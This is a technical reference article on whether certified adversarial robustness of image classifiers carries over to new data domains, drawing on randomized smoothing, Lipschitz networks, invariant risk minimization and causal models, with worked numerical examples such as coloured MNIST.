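# Can certified robustness transfer across domains when the causal factors of a prediction are shared?

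## Robustness certificates, domains and causal factors

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning concerned with proving limits on how far a model's output can change when its input changes. Most of the work concerns classifiers, which are models that assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers developed the field in response to the discovery in the early 2010s that a person with access to a trained image classifier can usually change the class it assigns to a picture by altering the picture too slightly for anyone to see. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the class assigned to a given picture.

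Domain generalization, a field related to certified robustness, studies how to keep models accurate on data from new sources. A model trained on one hospital's scans often does worse on another hospital's, even when nobody has attacked it. A common explanation is that the model learned a correlation that held only in the first hospital, and a common remedy is to make its predictions depend on causal factors, the properties that determine the label. Whether certified robustness survives a change of hospital, camera or drawing style is a question that involves both fields.

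### Attacks, defences and proofs

An attacker looks for the smallest change to an input that alters the predicted class. The usual measure of size is the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The best-known defence is adversarial training, which adds perturbed inputs with their correct labels to the training data. It usually helps, but it is an empirical defence, meaning that the only evidence for it is that the attacks tried so far have failed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, explains why adversarial training can't easily provide a guarantee. The training aims to minimize the worst loss that any small perturbation could cause, but the search for that worst case is only approximate, so the loss it actually minimizes is lower than the true worst case. Researchers have repeatedly shown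 that a new defence resists known attacks, only for a stronger or better-tuned attack to weaken it.

A certificate covers every perturbation up to its radius, whichever attack produces it. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because the distance to its decision boundary has a closed formula, but inputs may lie so close to that boundary that the certified radii are too small to be useful.

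### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is the most popular way to certify a large network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form, with a tighter guarantee than earlier work had proved.

The method starts from any classifier f, the base classifier. To classify an input x, add to every pixel value an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and run f on the result. Repeat this many times. The smoothed classifier g gives whichever class f returned most often. Write pA for the probability that f returns the most frequent class on a noisy copy of x, and pB for the probability of the runner-up. The theorem is that g gives the same answer at every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

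R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. On images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to this radius could change a single value by about 82 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or a thousand values by fewer than three levels each.

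The proof for two classes starts from the fact that a perturbation δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies. We know only that f assigns class A to a fraction pA of the cloud around x. Among all classifiers that fit this fact, the worst has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with class B on the side the cloud moves towards. For that classifier, the probability of A after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation. This probability drops to one half exactly when ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(pA), which in the example is again 0.32. Since no classifier that fits does worse, the guarantee holds for all of them. The argument does not depend on the architecture of f, its training, or the source of x.

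The certified radius is the largest that anyone can prove from pA and pB alone. It is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and often a cautious one, because real networks are rarely the worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found such a perturbation within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the certified images, and within twice the radius for 53%.

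Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so certification estimates it by random (Monte Carlo) sampling. The standard procedure classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most frequent class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that class comes up. From the count it derives a lower confidence bound on pA, and it takes one minus that bound as pB. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. With the usual setting α = 0.001, there is at most a 0.1% chance that it returns a radius within which the answer is not constant. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks from 0.320 to 0.316.

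Sampling also limits the radius: even if all n copies agree, the procedure can certify at most σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). At σ = 0.25, that is about 0.38 with 100 copies and 0.95 with 100,000. More noise raises the limit but also obscures the image and lowers accuracy, so engineers train the base classifier on noisy images. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a substitute that needs less computation, reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images in the standard way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

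### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

The other main approach needs no sampling and relies on a function's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Suppose a network computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Because the vector of scores can move at most L times as far as the input does, a small perturbation cannot erase a large enough lead of the top score over the second. For ℓ2 perturbations, the certified radius is this lead divided by L√2. A network with L = 1 and a lead of 0.5 has a certified radius of about 0.35. Computing it requires only one run of the network, and the certificate has no failure probability.

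L is hard to determine. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid bound, but it is too loose to be useful for an ordinary network, so designers build layers whose constant is 1 by construction. This constraint kept the networks small for years. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models.

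### From one input to a test set

A certificate covers a single input, so researchers rate a whole model by its certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of a test set that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The best smoothed ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. Ordinary accuracy was 67% for the classifier that did best at radius 0.5 and only 44% for the one that did best at radius 3.

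An input can fail this test because the answer is wrong, or because the answer is right but the radius is too small. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) splits the error this way in order to train against both parts. It reports results for a standard smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With σ = 0.25, the classifier's certified accuracy is 75% at radius 0, 60% at 0.25, 43% at 0.5, 26% at 0.75, and zero at radius 1, which is above the sampling ceiling. At radius 0.5, 57% of the images therefore fail. The classifier gets 25% of all images wrong, and gets another 32% right but with too small a radius.

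The same study reports the average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over the test set, counting wrong predictions as zero. The ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Joining the five CIFAR-10 figures with straight lines gives an area of 0.416, the ACR that Zhai and colleagues list for that model.

ACR is convenient but can be misleading. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach an arbitrarily large ACR, given enough noisy copies of each input. The paper compares such a constant classifier with a useful one on a task with two equally common classes at σ = 1. The useful classifier assigns 90% of the noisy copies of every input to the correct class. With 100 copies per input, its ACR is slightly higher than the constant classifier's,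 0.756 against 0.750. With 200 copies, the constant classifier has the higher ACR, 0.913 against 0.909, although it is wrong about half the inputs. This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Easy inputs therefore dominate the average. Since two domains may differ in how many easy inputs they contain, it is safer to compare their certified accuracy at several fixed radii.

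### Domains and causal factors

A domain is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which calls domains "environments", gives an example of how a network can fail when the domain changes. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most of camels show desert. A network can do well on these photographs by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

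A causal model can describe the failure precisely. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses one to design a certified classifier. Its variables are the domain D, the input X, the label Y, the causal factors C and the spurious features S. C and S both shape the input, but only C determines the label. In the example, C is the animal's form and S is the landscape. S may still correlate with Y, but the strength of that correlation changes between domains. The invariance assumption is that P(Y|C), the probability of the label given the causal factors, is the same in every domain. A model that recovered C from the input and predicted from C alone could then use the same rule in a new domain. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) adds the requirement that the relevant values of C occur in both domains.

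The assumption's plausibility depends on where the labels come from. If people label pictures by looking at them and follow the same conventions in every domain, the rule linking form to label plausibly stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues contrast this with an X-ray labelled from a biopsy of the same patient. In that case the tumour causes both the picture and the label, and the probability of a label given the picture may well vary between hospitals.

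Spurious features cause two kinds of difficulty. Some appear in only one domain, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches; Ye and colleagues call this diversity shift. Others appear in both domains but go with different labels, which is correlation shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of how models behave outside their training data, uses the same division and describes correlation shift as a change or reversal, at test time, of the spurious correlations in the training data. The distinction matters in practice because data sets tend to show mainly one kind of shift. Ye and colleagues measured mostly diversity shift in PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object) and Camelyon17 (tissue slides from several hospitals).

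The standard laboratory case of correlation shift is coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The recipe has four steps:

1. Give each image the label 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25, so that even perfect knowledge of the shape gives only 75% accuracy.
3. Choose a colour that matches the label, red for 1 and green for 0, but switch it with a probability that depends on the domain: 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second, 0.9 in the test domain.
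4. Paint the digit in that colour.

Shape causes the label, while colour is only correlated with it. A rule that uses colour alone is 80% and 90% accurate in the two training domains, better than a rule based on shape can achieve, but 10% accurate in the test domain, where the correlation is reversed. A network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour, reaching 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. A network given only grey images scored about 73% on both.

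Ye and colleagues measure correlation shift between two domains on a scale from 0 to 1. For each value z of a spurious feature, they add up the absolute differences in P(Y|z) between the domains over all labels. They weight each sum by √(p(z)q(z)), where p(z) and q(z) are the frequencies of z in the two domains, then add the weighted sums and halve the total. If z is colour alone and both labels are equally common, the shift between the second training domain and the test domain is 0.8. The shift between the two training domains is only 0.1, and it is the only evidence in the training data that the correlation can change.

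### One question or three

"Does certified robustness transfer?" can mean three things, and the answers differ.

If certified robustness means the stability of a single prediction, the answer is yes, almost by definition. A certificate describes the function that the model computes around one point, and neither the smoothing theorem nor a Lipschitz bound depends on a data distribution. The certification procedure can therefore be run on an image from a new hospital, and the 0.1% failure probability still holds because it concerns only the random noise. However, the new image needs its own certificate, since one computed for an image in the old domain will seldom have a large enough radius to cover its counterpart in the new one. For example, repainting a stroke of 100 fully lit pixels from red to green changes 200 colour values by the full amount, an ℓ2 distance of about 14, while smoothing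 at σ = 0.25 certifies a radius of at most 0.95. Shortcuts in the certification procedure can also make it depend on the domain. *RRISE* replaces most of the sampling with a network that predicts the class probabilities, and corrects its predictions by conformal calibration, a statistical adjustment on held-out data. Such guarantees normally require new inputs to resemble the calibration data, so a change of domain can undermine the certificate.

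A certificate bounds the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted class. It does not show whether the prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that where a model is confidently wrong, a certificate shows only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) base a critique of the whole field on this limitation in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. A certificate also does not show whether somebody has already tampered with the input, because adversarial examples can have certificates too. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same class with an expectation of 0.75 everywhere, so that every input gets a useless certificate. They add that a certificate holds only for the kind of perturbation it was computed for, so one for small pixel changes is unlikely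 to cover a rotation, and that benchmark results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet may not carry over to other data.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may amount to "security theater". They grant that partial protection is still protection, but expect users to read "guaranteed" as meaning more than it does. The paper offers no measurements of users to support this prediction. Even without it, certified answers can be wrong, and this matters most in a new domain. Researchers can check which certified answers are right on a labelled test set, but nobody can yet do this in a hospital that has just installed the model. If the correlation between spurious features and labels is reversed there, the certificates will look the same as before.

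The remaining reading concerns certified accuracy in the target domain, the share of inputs there that are both correctly classified and certified. This share depends on the data distribution, so it can change even when the model does not. For example, a smoothed classifier for coloured MNIST might use only colour. Noise at σ = 0.25 hardly hides a digit's colour, so nearly all noisy copies of an image would get the same label, and nearly every image would get a certified radius close to the maximum of 0.95. Certified accuracy at radius 0.9 would be about 85% over the two training domains and 10% in the test domain, even though every certificate would still be valid.

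Real classifiers use both shape and colour, and their radii shrink as well. Qiao and colleagues found that randomized smoothing at σ = 0.25 reached 72% accuracy and an ACR of 0.37 on plain MNIST, against 21% and 0.07 on the test domain of coloured MNIST. Dividing ACR by accuracy gives the mean radius among correct answers, which is roughly 0.51 on the plain digits and 0.33 on the coloured ones. These results compare two data sets rather than one model before and after a change of domain, but they fit Qiao and colleagues' explanation that when colour and shape point to different labels, predictions vary more across the noisy copies, which lowers pA and therefore the radius.

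Certified accuracy at radius r is thus the accuracy in the target domain multiplied by the share of correct answers whose certified radius is at least r. The invariance assumption is relevant to accuracy, since a rule from C to Y that stays the same can stay correct. It does not constrain the share of correct answers that reach radius r, which depends on how far the new domain's inputs lie from the classifier's decision boundary.

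## Assumptions under which certified accuracy carries over

For a given value of the causal factors C, neither the accuracy nor the share of correct answers with a large enough radius can change between domains if the prediction and its radius depend on C alone and the label depends on C in the same way everywhere. The domains can then differ only in how often each value of C occurs. Four assumptions bring this about:

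1. The encoder's output depends on C alone. Two images with the same causal factors get the same representation in both domains, whatever their spurious features S.
2. The smoothing noise goes onto the encoder's output, not onto the image.
3. The encoder has a known Lipschitz constant L.
4. P(Y|C) is the same in both domains.

### The derivation

The certificate for such a classifier comes from Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*. Their aim was speed. If the noise enters after the encoder, only the final classifier has to process thousands of noisy copies, which cut the time for a CIFAR-10 image from about 12 seconds to 8. Smoothing the final classifier gives a radius R_z around the representation. An attacker changes the image rather than the representation, but a change to the image smaller than R_z/L moves the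 representation by less than R_z. The certified radius for the image is therefore R_z/L. (The theorem as printed gives the constant L to the final classifier, evidently by a slip, since the proof needs it for the encoder.)

The same radius follows from a lemma that Brau and colleagues use to treat smoothing as a Lipschitz bound. If pA is the smoothed probability of the top class, Φ⁻¹(pA) changes by at most 1/σ per unit change in the representation, and so by at most L/σ per unit change in the image.

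The remaining steps are this reference's own derivation. All images with causal factors c have the same representation, so they share a predicted class G(c) and a certified radius R(c). Define

a_r(c) = P(Y = G(c) | C = c) if R(c) ≥ r, and 0 otherwise.

This is the probability that an image with causal factors c is both correctly classified and certified at radius r. The trained model fixes G and R, and the invariance assumption fixes P(Y|C), so a_r is the same function in every domain. Certified accuracy in domain d is its average over that domain's distribution of C:

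CA_r(d) = Σ P_d(c) a_r(c), summed over all values c.

Monte Carlo sampling makes the computed radius slightly random, but the noise acts on a representation that depends only on c, so the formula still holds if a_r(c) stands for the average over that noise.

The certified accuracies of two domains can now differ only because their distributions of C differ. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all values. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no value in common. Because a_r(c) lies between 0 and 1, the certified accuracies differ by at most the total variation distance between P_d(C) and P_d′(C). If a_r(c) lies between m and M, this limit shrinks to (M − m) times that distance. Published bounds on error in a new domain use other measures, such as Hellinger and Wasserstein distance.

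### A drop with every causal relation intact

Suppose digits come in neat and sloppy handwriting, and the mix of shapes within each style is the same in both domains. At some radius r, the model's certified accuracy is 0.9 on neat digits and 0.4 on sloppy ones. Neat digits make up 80% of the source domain and 30% of the target domain.

- Source: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80
- Target: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

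Certified accuracy falls by 25 points even though shape still determines the label in the same way and the encoder ignores everything else. The total variation distance is 0.5, so the general limit allows a drop of up to 50 points. The actual drop is this distance multiplied by the difference in certified accuracy between the two styles, or 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.25.

Certified accuracy within each style does carry over, so anyone who knows the mix of styles in the target domain can predict the 0.55 from source data without target labels.

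*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) offers a way to check whether a drop in ordinary accuracy is of this harmless-looking kind. In its example, a model that predicts employment from census data is trained in West Virginia, where its accuracy is 70%, and used in Maryland, where it is 61%. The method compares both domains with a shared distribution, which gives most weight to cases common in both. This splits the drop into three parts: more cases that were already hard in training, a changed relation between features and outcome, and cases that were rare or absent in training. The same arithmetic works for certified accuracy with C as the feature. For the digits, the shared distribution is 58% neat and has a certified accuracy of 0.69. The drop splits into 0.11 for familiar hard cases, zero for a changed relation, and 0.14 for cases that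 were rarer in training. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the first and third parts is somewhat arbitrary. The second part is the informative one because it must be zero under the four assumptions.

An average change of zero could hide opposite changes in different groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore searches for subgroups with large performance drops, after an expert has chosen the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop that matter. A large drop in certified accuracy at a fixed value of C would show that at least one of the assumptions is false.

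### How each assumption can fail

The relation between C and the label may change between domains. Suppose the task is to separate low digits from high ones, and the source domain's staff counted 5 as high but the target domain's staff count it as low. The images, representations and radii stay the same, but every certified correct answer on a 5 becomes a certified error. If a tenth of the digits are 5s, certified accuracy falls by up to 10 percentage points. But if the probability of each label given C changes by at most ε, the gap in certified accuracy between the domains is at most the total variation distance plus ε.

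An encoder that also uses S can lose certified accuracy in a new domain even if it makes no additional errors. This can be seen in a two-variable example from *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021). Each input has a causal coordinate x₁ and a spurious coordinate x₂, both 0 or 1, and the label equals x₁. Suppose x₂ agrees with x₁ in 90% of source inputs and 10% of target inputs. The rule "answer 1 if x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 0.75" is always right in both domains, but its decision boundary is 0.67 away from inputs whose coordinates agree and 0.22 away from the others. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.4 is therefore 90% in the source domain and 10% in the target domain. The rule "answer 1 if x₁ > 0.5" has a boundary 0.5 away from every input, so its certified accuracy at that radius is 100% in both domains. Ahuja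 and colleagues used the example to show that many rules that give weight to x₂ have zero error in every training domain, and that adding more training domains of this kind does not rule them out.

It is also not enough to check that the encoder's outputs have the same distribution in both domains. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, discuss "label-flipping" features, whose correlation with the label has opposite signs in the two domains. Colour is such a feature in coloured MNIST, but about half the digits are red in every domain, so an encoder that encodes only colour passes the check.

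When the target domain contains values of C that never occurred in training, the formula for certified accuracy still holds, but nobody has measured a_r at those values. A model trained to separate low digits from high ones without seeing a 7 might treat a 7 like a 1. It could then give every 7 the wrong label with a large radius. In a target domain of 7s alone, the total variation distance is 1, so the bound allows any certified accuracy from 0 to 100%. Ahuja and colleagues proved that for linear classification no algorithm can guarantee success in this situation, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well but classify the new values differently. In linear regression, the numerical labels determine the slope, so the fitted relation can extend beyond the training range.

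Adding the noise to the raw image makes stability depend on more than C. For example, suppose an image has a single pixel whose value is s for one class and −s for the other, where the sign is causal and the contrast s is spurious. A classifier that uses only the sign is always right, and its output depends on C alone. With Gaussian noise on the pixel, the probability of the correct class is Φ(s/σ), and the certified radius is s. If the contrast is 1 in the source domain and 0.2 in the target domain, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 falls from 100% to zero.

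Moving the noise to the encoder's output would restore transfer here, but certified accuracy at radius 0.5 would be zero in both domains. The encoder would have to represent pixel values of 0.2 and 1 identically, so high-contrast images would have the same certified radius as faint ones. That radius must be below 0.5, because 0.2 and −0.2 are only 0.4 apart and the classifier has to separate them. In general, the radius R(c) cannot exceed the distance from the most vulnerable image with causal factors c to the nearest image that the model classifies differently. An encoder that ignores S over a wide range of conditions may therefore have smaller certified radii in the source domain than one that does not.

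Finally, the perturbation may alter C itself. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked an MNIST model with a certified accuracy of 87% against any perturbation that changes each pixel by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they tried to turn each digit into a different one, rather than change the model's prediction. When they altered the images by hand, 88% of attempts succeeded, meaning that at least 70% of the people asked agreed on a new label. The model's predictions matched the human labels on only 12% of the hand-made images. The certificates were valid because the predictions did not change, but those predictions were wrong for the altered digits.

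The formula for CA_r(d) still holds when a perturbation within radius r can change an image's true label, because it compares the prediction with the label of the unperturbed image. But certified accuracy can then no longer be interpreted as accuracy under attack, since that requires a radius too small to change the true label. The largest such radius may differ between domains. For example, it takes a smaller perturbation to change the true label of a faint digit than of a bold one.

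### When an encoder for C can exist

The assumption about the encoder presupposes that an image contains enough information about C. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo et al., 2025) gives conditions for a classifier that is optimal in every domain, including unseen ones. The first, label identifiability, requires that any two values of C that can produce exactly the same image also give the same label probabilities. If a hastily written 1 and 7 look identical, for example, one domain might contain only the 1 and another only the 7, and no single answer to that image is best in both. Vuong and colleagues prove that a classifier that is optimal in every domain exists if and only if this condition holds.

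Their second condition, causal support, requires every value of C to occur in at least one training domain. Given both conditions, a classifier that is optimal in all training domains is optimal everywhere if any one of the following is also true:

- The encoder extracts the causal factors, or something equivalent for predicting the label, and ignores the rest.
- The training domains together contain every combination of C and S.
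- The classifier remains optimal when the training images undergo every transformation that leaves C intact.

Using the last of these requires knowledge of the task. Changing the colours in a picture preserves the labels of most objects, but not a label for the state of a traffic light.

The proof for the first item expresses the expected loss in any domain as an average, over that domain's distribution of C, of a function that all domains share. For certified accuracy, the corresponding function is a_r(c). But Vuong and colleagues guarantee that no other classifier would do better in the new domain, not that accuracy stays the same. A classifier can be optimal in both domains of the handwriting example and still drop from 0.80 to 0.55.

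Vuong and colleagues also prove a necessary condition on the encoder: it must keep all the information in the image about the causal features. Training methods that push for invariance can violate this condition by discarding too much. Ahuja and colleagues had proposed one such method, which combines invariance with a penalty on the information the encoder retains, and proved that it works when the training domains cover the relevant feature values. Vuong and colleagues tested the penalty on PACS. Raising its weight from 1 to 100 reduced accuracy on sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%, while accuracy on photographs stayed above 97%. They explain that sketches lack the textures and backgrounds that a heavily penalized encoder relies on. A penalty this large might damage any model, but the contrast between sketches and photographs fits their explanation.

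The broader evidence for their theory is weaker. Across five image collections, average accuracy on unseen domains was 63.3% for ordinary training, 61.6% for invariant risk minimization, and 64.6% for their own method, which aligns representations only among inputs with the same predicted label. These figures measure ordinary accuracy, and the method's 1.3-point lead over ordinary training could have several causes. The proofs also assume unlimited data from each training domain. Vuong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify the sufficient conditions with few training domains, so determining whether a trained encoder has found C remains a separate problem.

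### When the label causes the features

So far we have assumed that the causal factors determine the label. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that in many prediction tasks, called anticausal, the label causes the features instead. For example, when a person writes a 7, the label is the digit they intend to write, and that intention produces the image.

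Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect does not change merely because the cause becomes more or less common. If the features C cause the label Y (a causal task), P(Y|C) stays the same when the frequency of C changes. If the label causes the features (an anticausal task), P(C|Y) stays the same when class frequencies change, but P(Y|C) does not, because by Bayes' rule it depends on those frequencies. Recognizing handwritten digits is anticausal if the label records what the writer meant, and causal if it records what a reader saw.

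Suppose that an ambiguous shape makes up 10% of all 1s and 30% of all 7s. If 1s and 7s are equally common, 75% of the ambiguous shapes are 7s. If only a tenth of the digits are 7s and the rest are 1s, the share is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.09), or 25%. A classifier that labels this shape "7" is therefore right on 75% of the ambiguous shapes in the first case and 25% in the second, although its certificate is the same in both.

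The positive result has a counterpart for this case, also derived here, which keeps the assumptions about the encoder and the noise but replaces the invariance of P(Y|C) with that of P(C|Y). Let b_r(y) be the share of inputs of class y that the model classifies correctly with a radius of at least r. This share is the same in every domain, and certified accuracy is its average weighted by class frequency. The gap in certified accuracy between two domains is therefore at most the total variation distance between their class frequencies. If all radii in the example are at least r, the share is 90% for the 1s and 100% for the 7s. Certified accuracy is then 0.95 when the classes are equally frequent and 0.91 when only a tenth of the inputs are 7s, so the gap is 0.04, well below the bound of 0.4. This version is easier to use than the causal one because class frequencies are easier to estimate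 than the distribution of unobserved causal factors.

A theorem restated in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a paper on changes in where data come from, leads to the equivalent conclusion for ordinary predictions. It concerns predictors whose output for a case would not change if the case had come from a different source. In an anticausal task, such a predictor's error rate depends only on its performance within each class and on the class frequencies.

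Class frequencies matter only where C leaves the label uncertain. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that if the features determine the label completely, P(Y|X) stays fixed even when the label causes the features. Without the ambiguous shape, a shortage of 7s would not change the correct label for any image.

When an input is ambiguous, using the same rule in every domain can lower certified accuracy. In the domain with few 7s, answering "1" to the ambiguous shape would raise certified accuracy from 0.91 to 0.97. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification, describes this difficulty for invariant risk minimization, a method for finding a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training domain. In sentiment analysis, where a writer's opinion produces the words, a strict invariance constraint can keep a classifier from adjusting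 to the proportion of positive reviews in each domain. Wu and colleagues instead look for features whose distribution within each class is stable across domains, and use them to correct for changed class frequencies without labels from the target domain. The corrected classifier needs new certificates because it is a different function.

### When only part of the relation is stable

Even the class-wise distribution of the features may be only partly stable. In *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, Goddard and Xiang (2026) study what a classifier can learn from labelled source data and unlabelled target data when the process that generates the label changes between domains. They split the probability of the label given some features x into two components. One is the same in every domain, so a classifier can learn it from the source data. The other may change,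 but unlabelled target data is enough to estimate it because it does not involve the label.

The split relies on a variable B that the label influences in the same way in every domain. With two classes, suppose source data show that at a given x the average of B is 10 for class 1 and 4 for class 2. If p is the target probability of class 1 at that x, the target average of B there must be 10p + 4(1 − p), so an observed average of 5.5 gives p = 0.25. If the source average at that x was 8.5, the source probability of class 1 was 0.75. The calculation then shows, without any target labels, that the most likely label has changed from class 1 to class 2.

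Goddard and Xiang prove that the split works under the following conditions. With K classes, there must be K − 1 variables like B, each directly influenced by the label through a mechanism that is the same in every domain. The features x must include everything else that directly influences those variables and exclude anything the label influences. The classes must also affect the variables differently enough for the equations to have a unique solution. Goddard and Xiang also prove that, with high probability, the target error of the classifier their algorithm selects exceeds that of the best classifier of this type by at most a sum of terms for departures from invariance, estimation error and limited target data.

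The first test used two-class simulations that reversed the direction in which some features affected the label. The method averaged about 95% accuracy, against about 45% for an ordinary neural network. In the second test, the task was to predict a lamp's brightness, in three levels, from sensor readings in a tabletop optical device. The neural-network version of the method outperformed every alternative for all three choices of target domain. Both tests satisfied the main condition by design, because the interventions did not act on the variables that the label influences. The results show that the method can exploit a stable mechanism, but not how often one is available in hospital data or photographs.

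The theorems cover ordinary error rather than certified radii, but they could still help with certified accuracy. If the variables allow an estimate of P(Y|C) in the target domain, substituting it for the source value in a_r(c) gives the existing model's certified accuracy there without target labels. This extension is also this reference's own, and it requires the features x to include the causal factors or an equivalent representation. Goddard and Xiang leave to future work guarantees that weaken gradually when the mechanism assumed to be stable changes slightly between domains.

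## Bounds on error in a new domain, from distance and from causal diagrams

The positive results so far concern a classifier that ignores spurious features. Nobody can confirm this for most trained networks, so other researchers have looked for guarantees that cover any model, as long as the new domain does not differ too much from the old one. Some measure the distance between the two data distributions and calculate how far the error can rise within that distance. Others start from a causal diagram that marks which parts of the data-generating process may differ, and calculate how far the error can rise if only those parts change.

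Both approaches bound an average over a population, usually the error rate, which the literature calls the risk. They do not certify individual inputs against an attacker. A hospital can know that a model misclassifies at most 10% of its scans without knowing whether a small alteration would change the prediction for a particular scan. Only a certified radius can settle that, but a population bound can limit how many scans lack a certified radius.

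### Distance as the average size of a change

In 2017, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi proposed an early guarantee based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance between inputs from the two domains when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. The guarantee requires a smooth loss and a smooth model, and calculating it requires a limit on how quickly the network's gradient can change. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) write in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* that this restricts the method to small networks. In their comparison on simulated data, the guarantee soon became vacuous as the shift grew.

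Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, avoided the smoothness requirement by applying a random transformation to each image before classifying it. Unlike randomized smoothing, their method needs only one run of the network per prediction.

For colour shifts, the transformation multiplies the red, green and blue values of an image by 2 raised to the powers θ_R, θ_G and θ_B, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. The size of the shift is the ℓ2 norm of the three exponents. Doubling red and halving green, for example, has exponents (1, −1, 0) and size 1.41. The model draws its own random exponents from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. If the target domain lies within Wasserstein distance ε of the source domain, the model's accuracies in the two domains differ by at most

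2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1.

The proof pairs each source image with a target image that has the same label, so that the average distance between paired images is at most ε. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the two images in a pair gives two overlapping distributions. Any classifier's probability of being correct differs between them by at most their total variation distance, which is 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1 when the images are d apart. This function is concave in d, so its average over all pairs is at most its value at the average distance.

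*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives σ = 10 as the noise level for one of the main colour-shift results on CIFAR-10. At that level, an average shift of size 1.41 lowers accuracy by at most 5.6 percentage points, and one of size 10 lowers it by at most 38. At σ = 0.8, the bound for the smaller shift is 62 points. But noise at σ = 10 usually makes one colour channel far brighter than the other two, so most images the network receives are in a single colour.

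Kumar and colleagues also tested a model that picks one of the three colour channels at random, rescales it to a maximum of 1 and sets the other two to zero. Since a colour shift only multiplies each channel by a constant, the rescaling removes it. The certified bound on CIFAR-10 accuracy was 87.1% at every distance. For hue shifts, a similar method that rotates all hues by a random angle gave 87.9%. Neither bound requires knowing the distance, because the model discards the property that changes. Designing such a model requires knowing in advance that colour balance can change without affecting the label.

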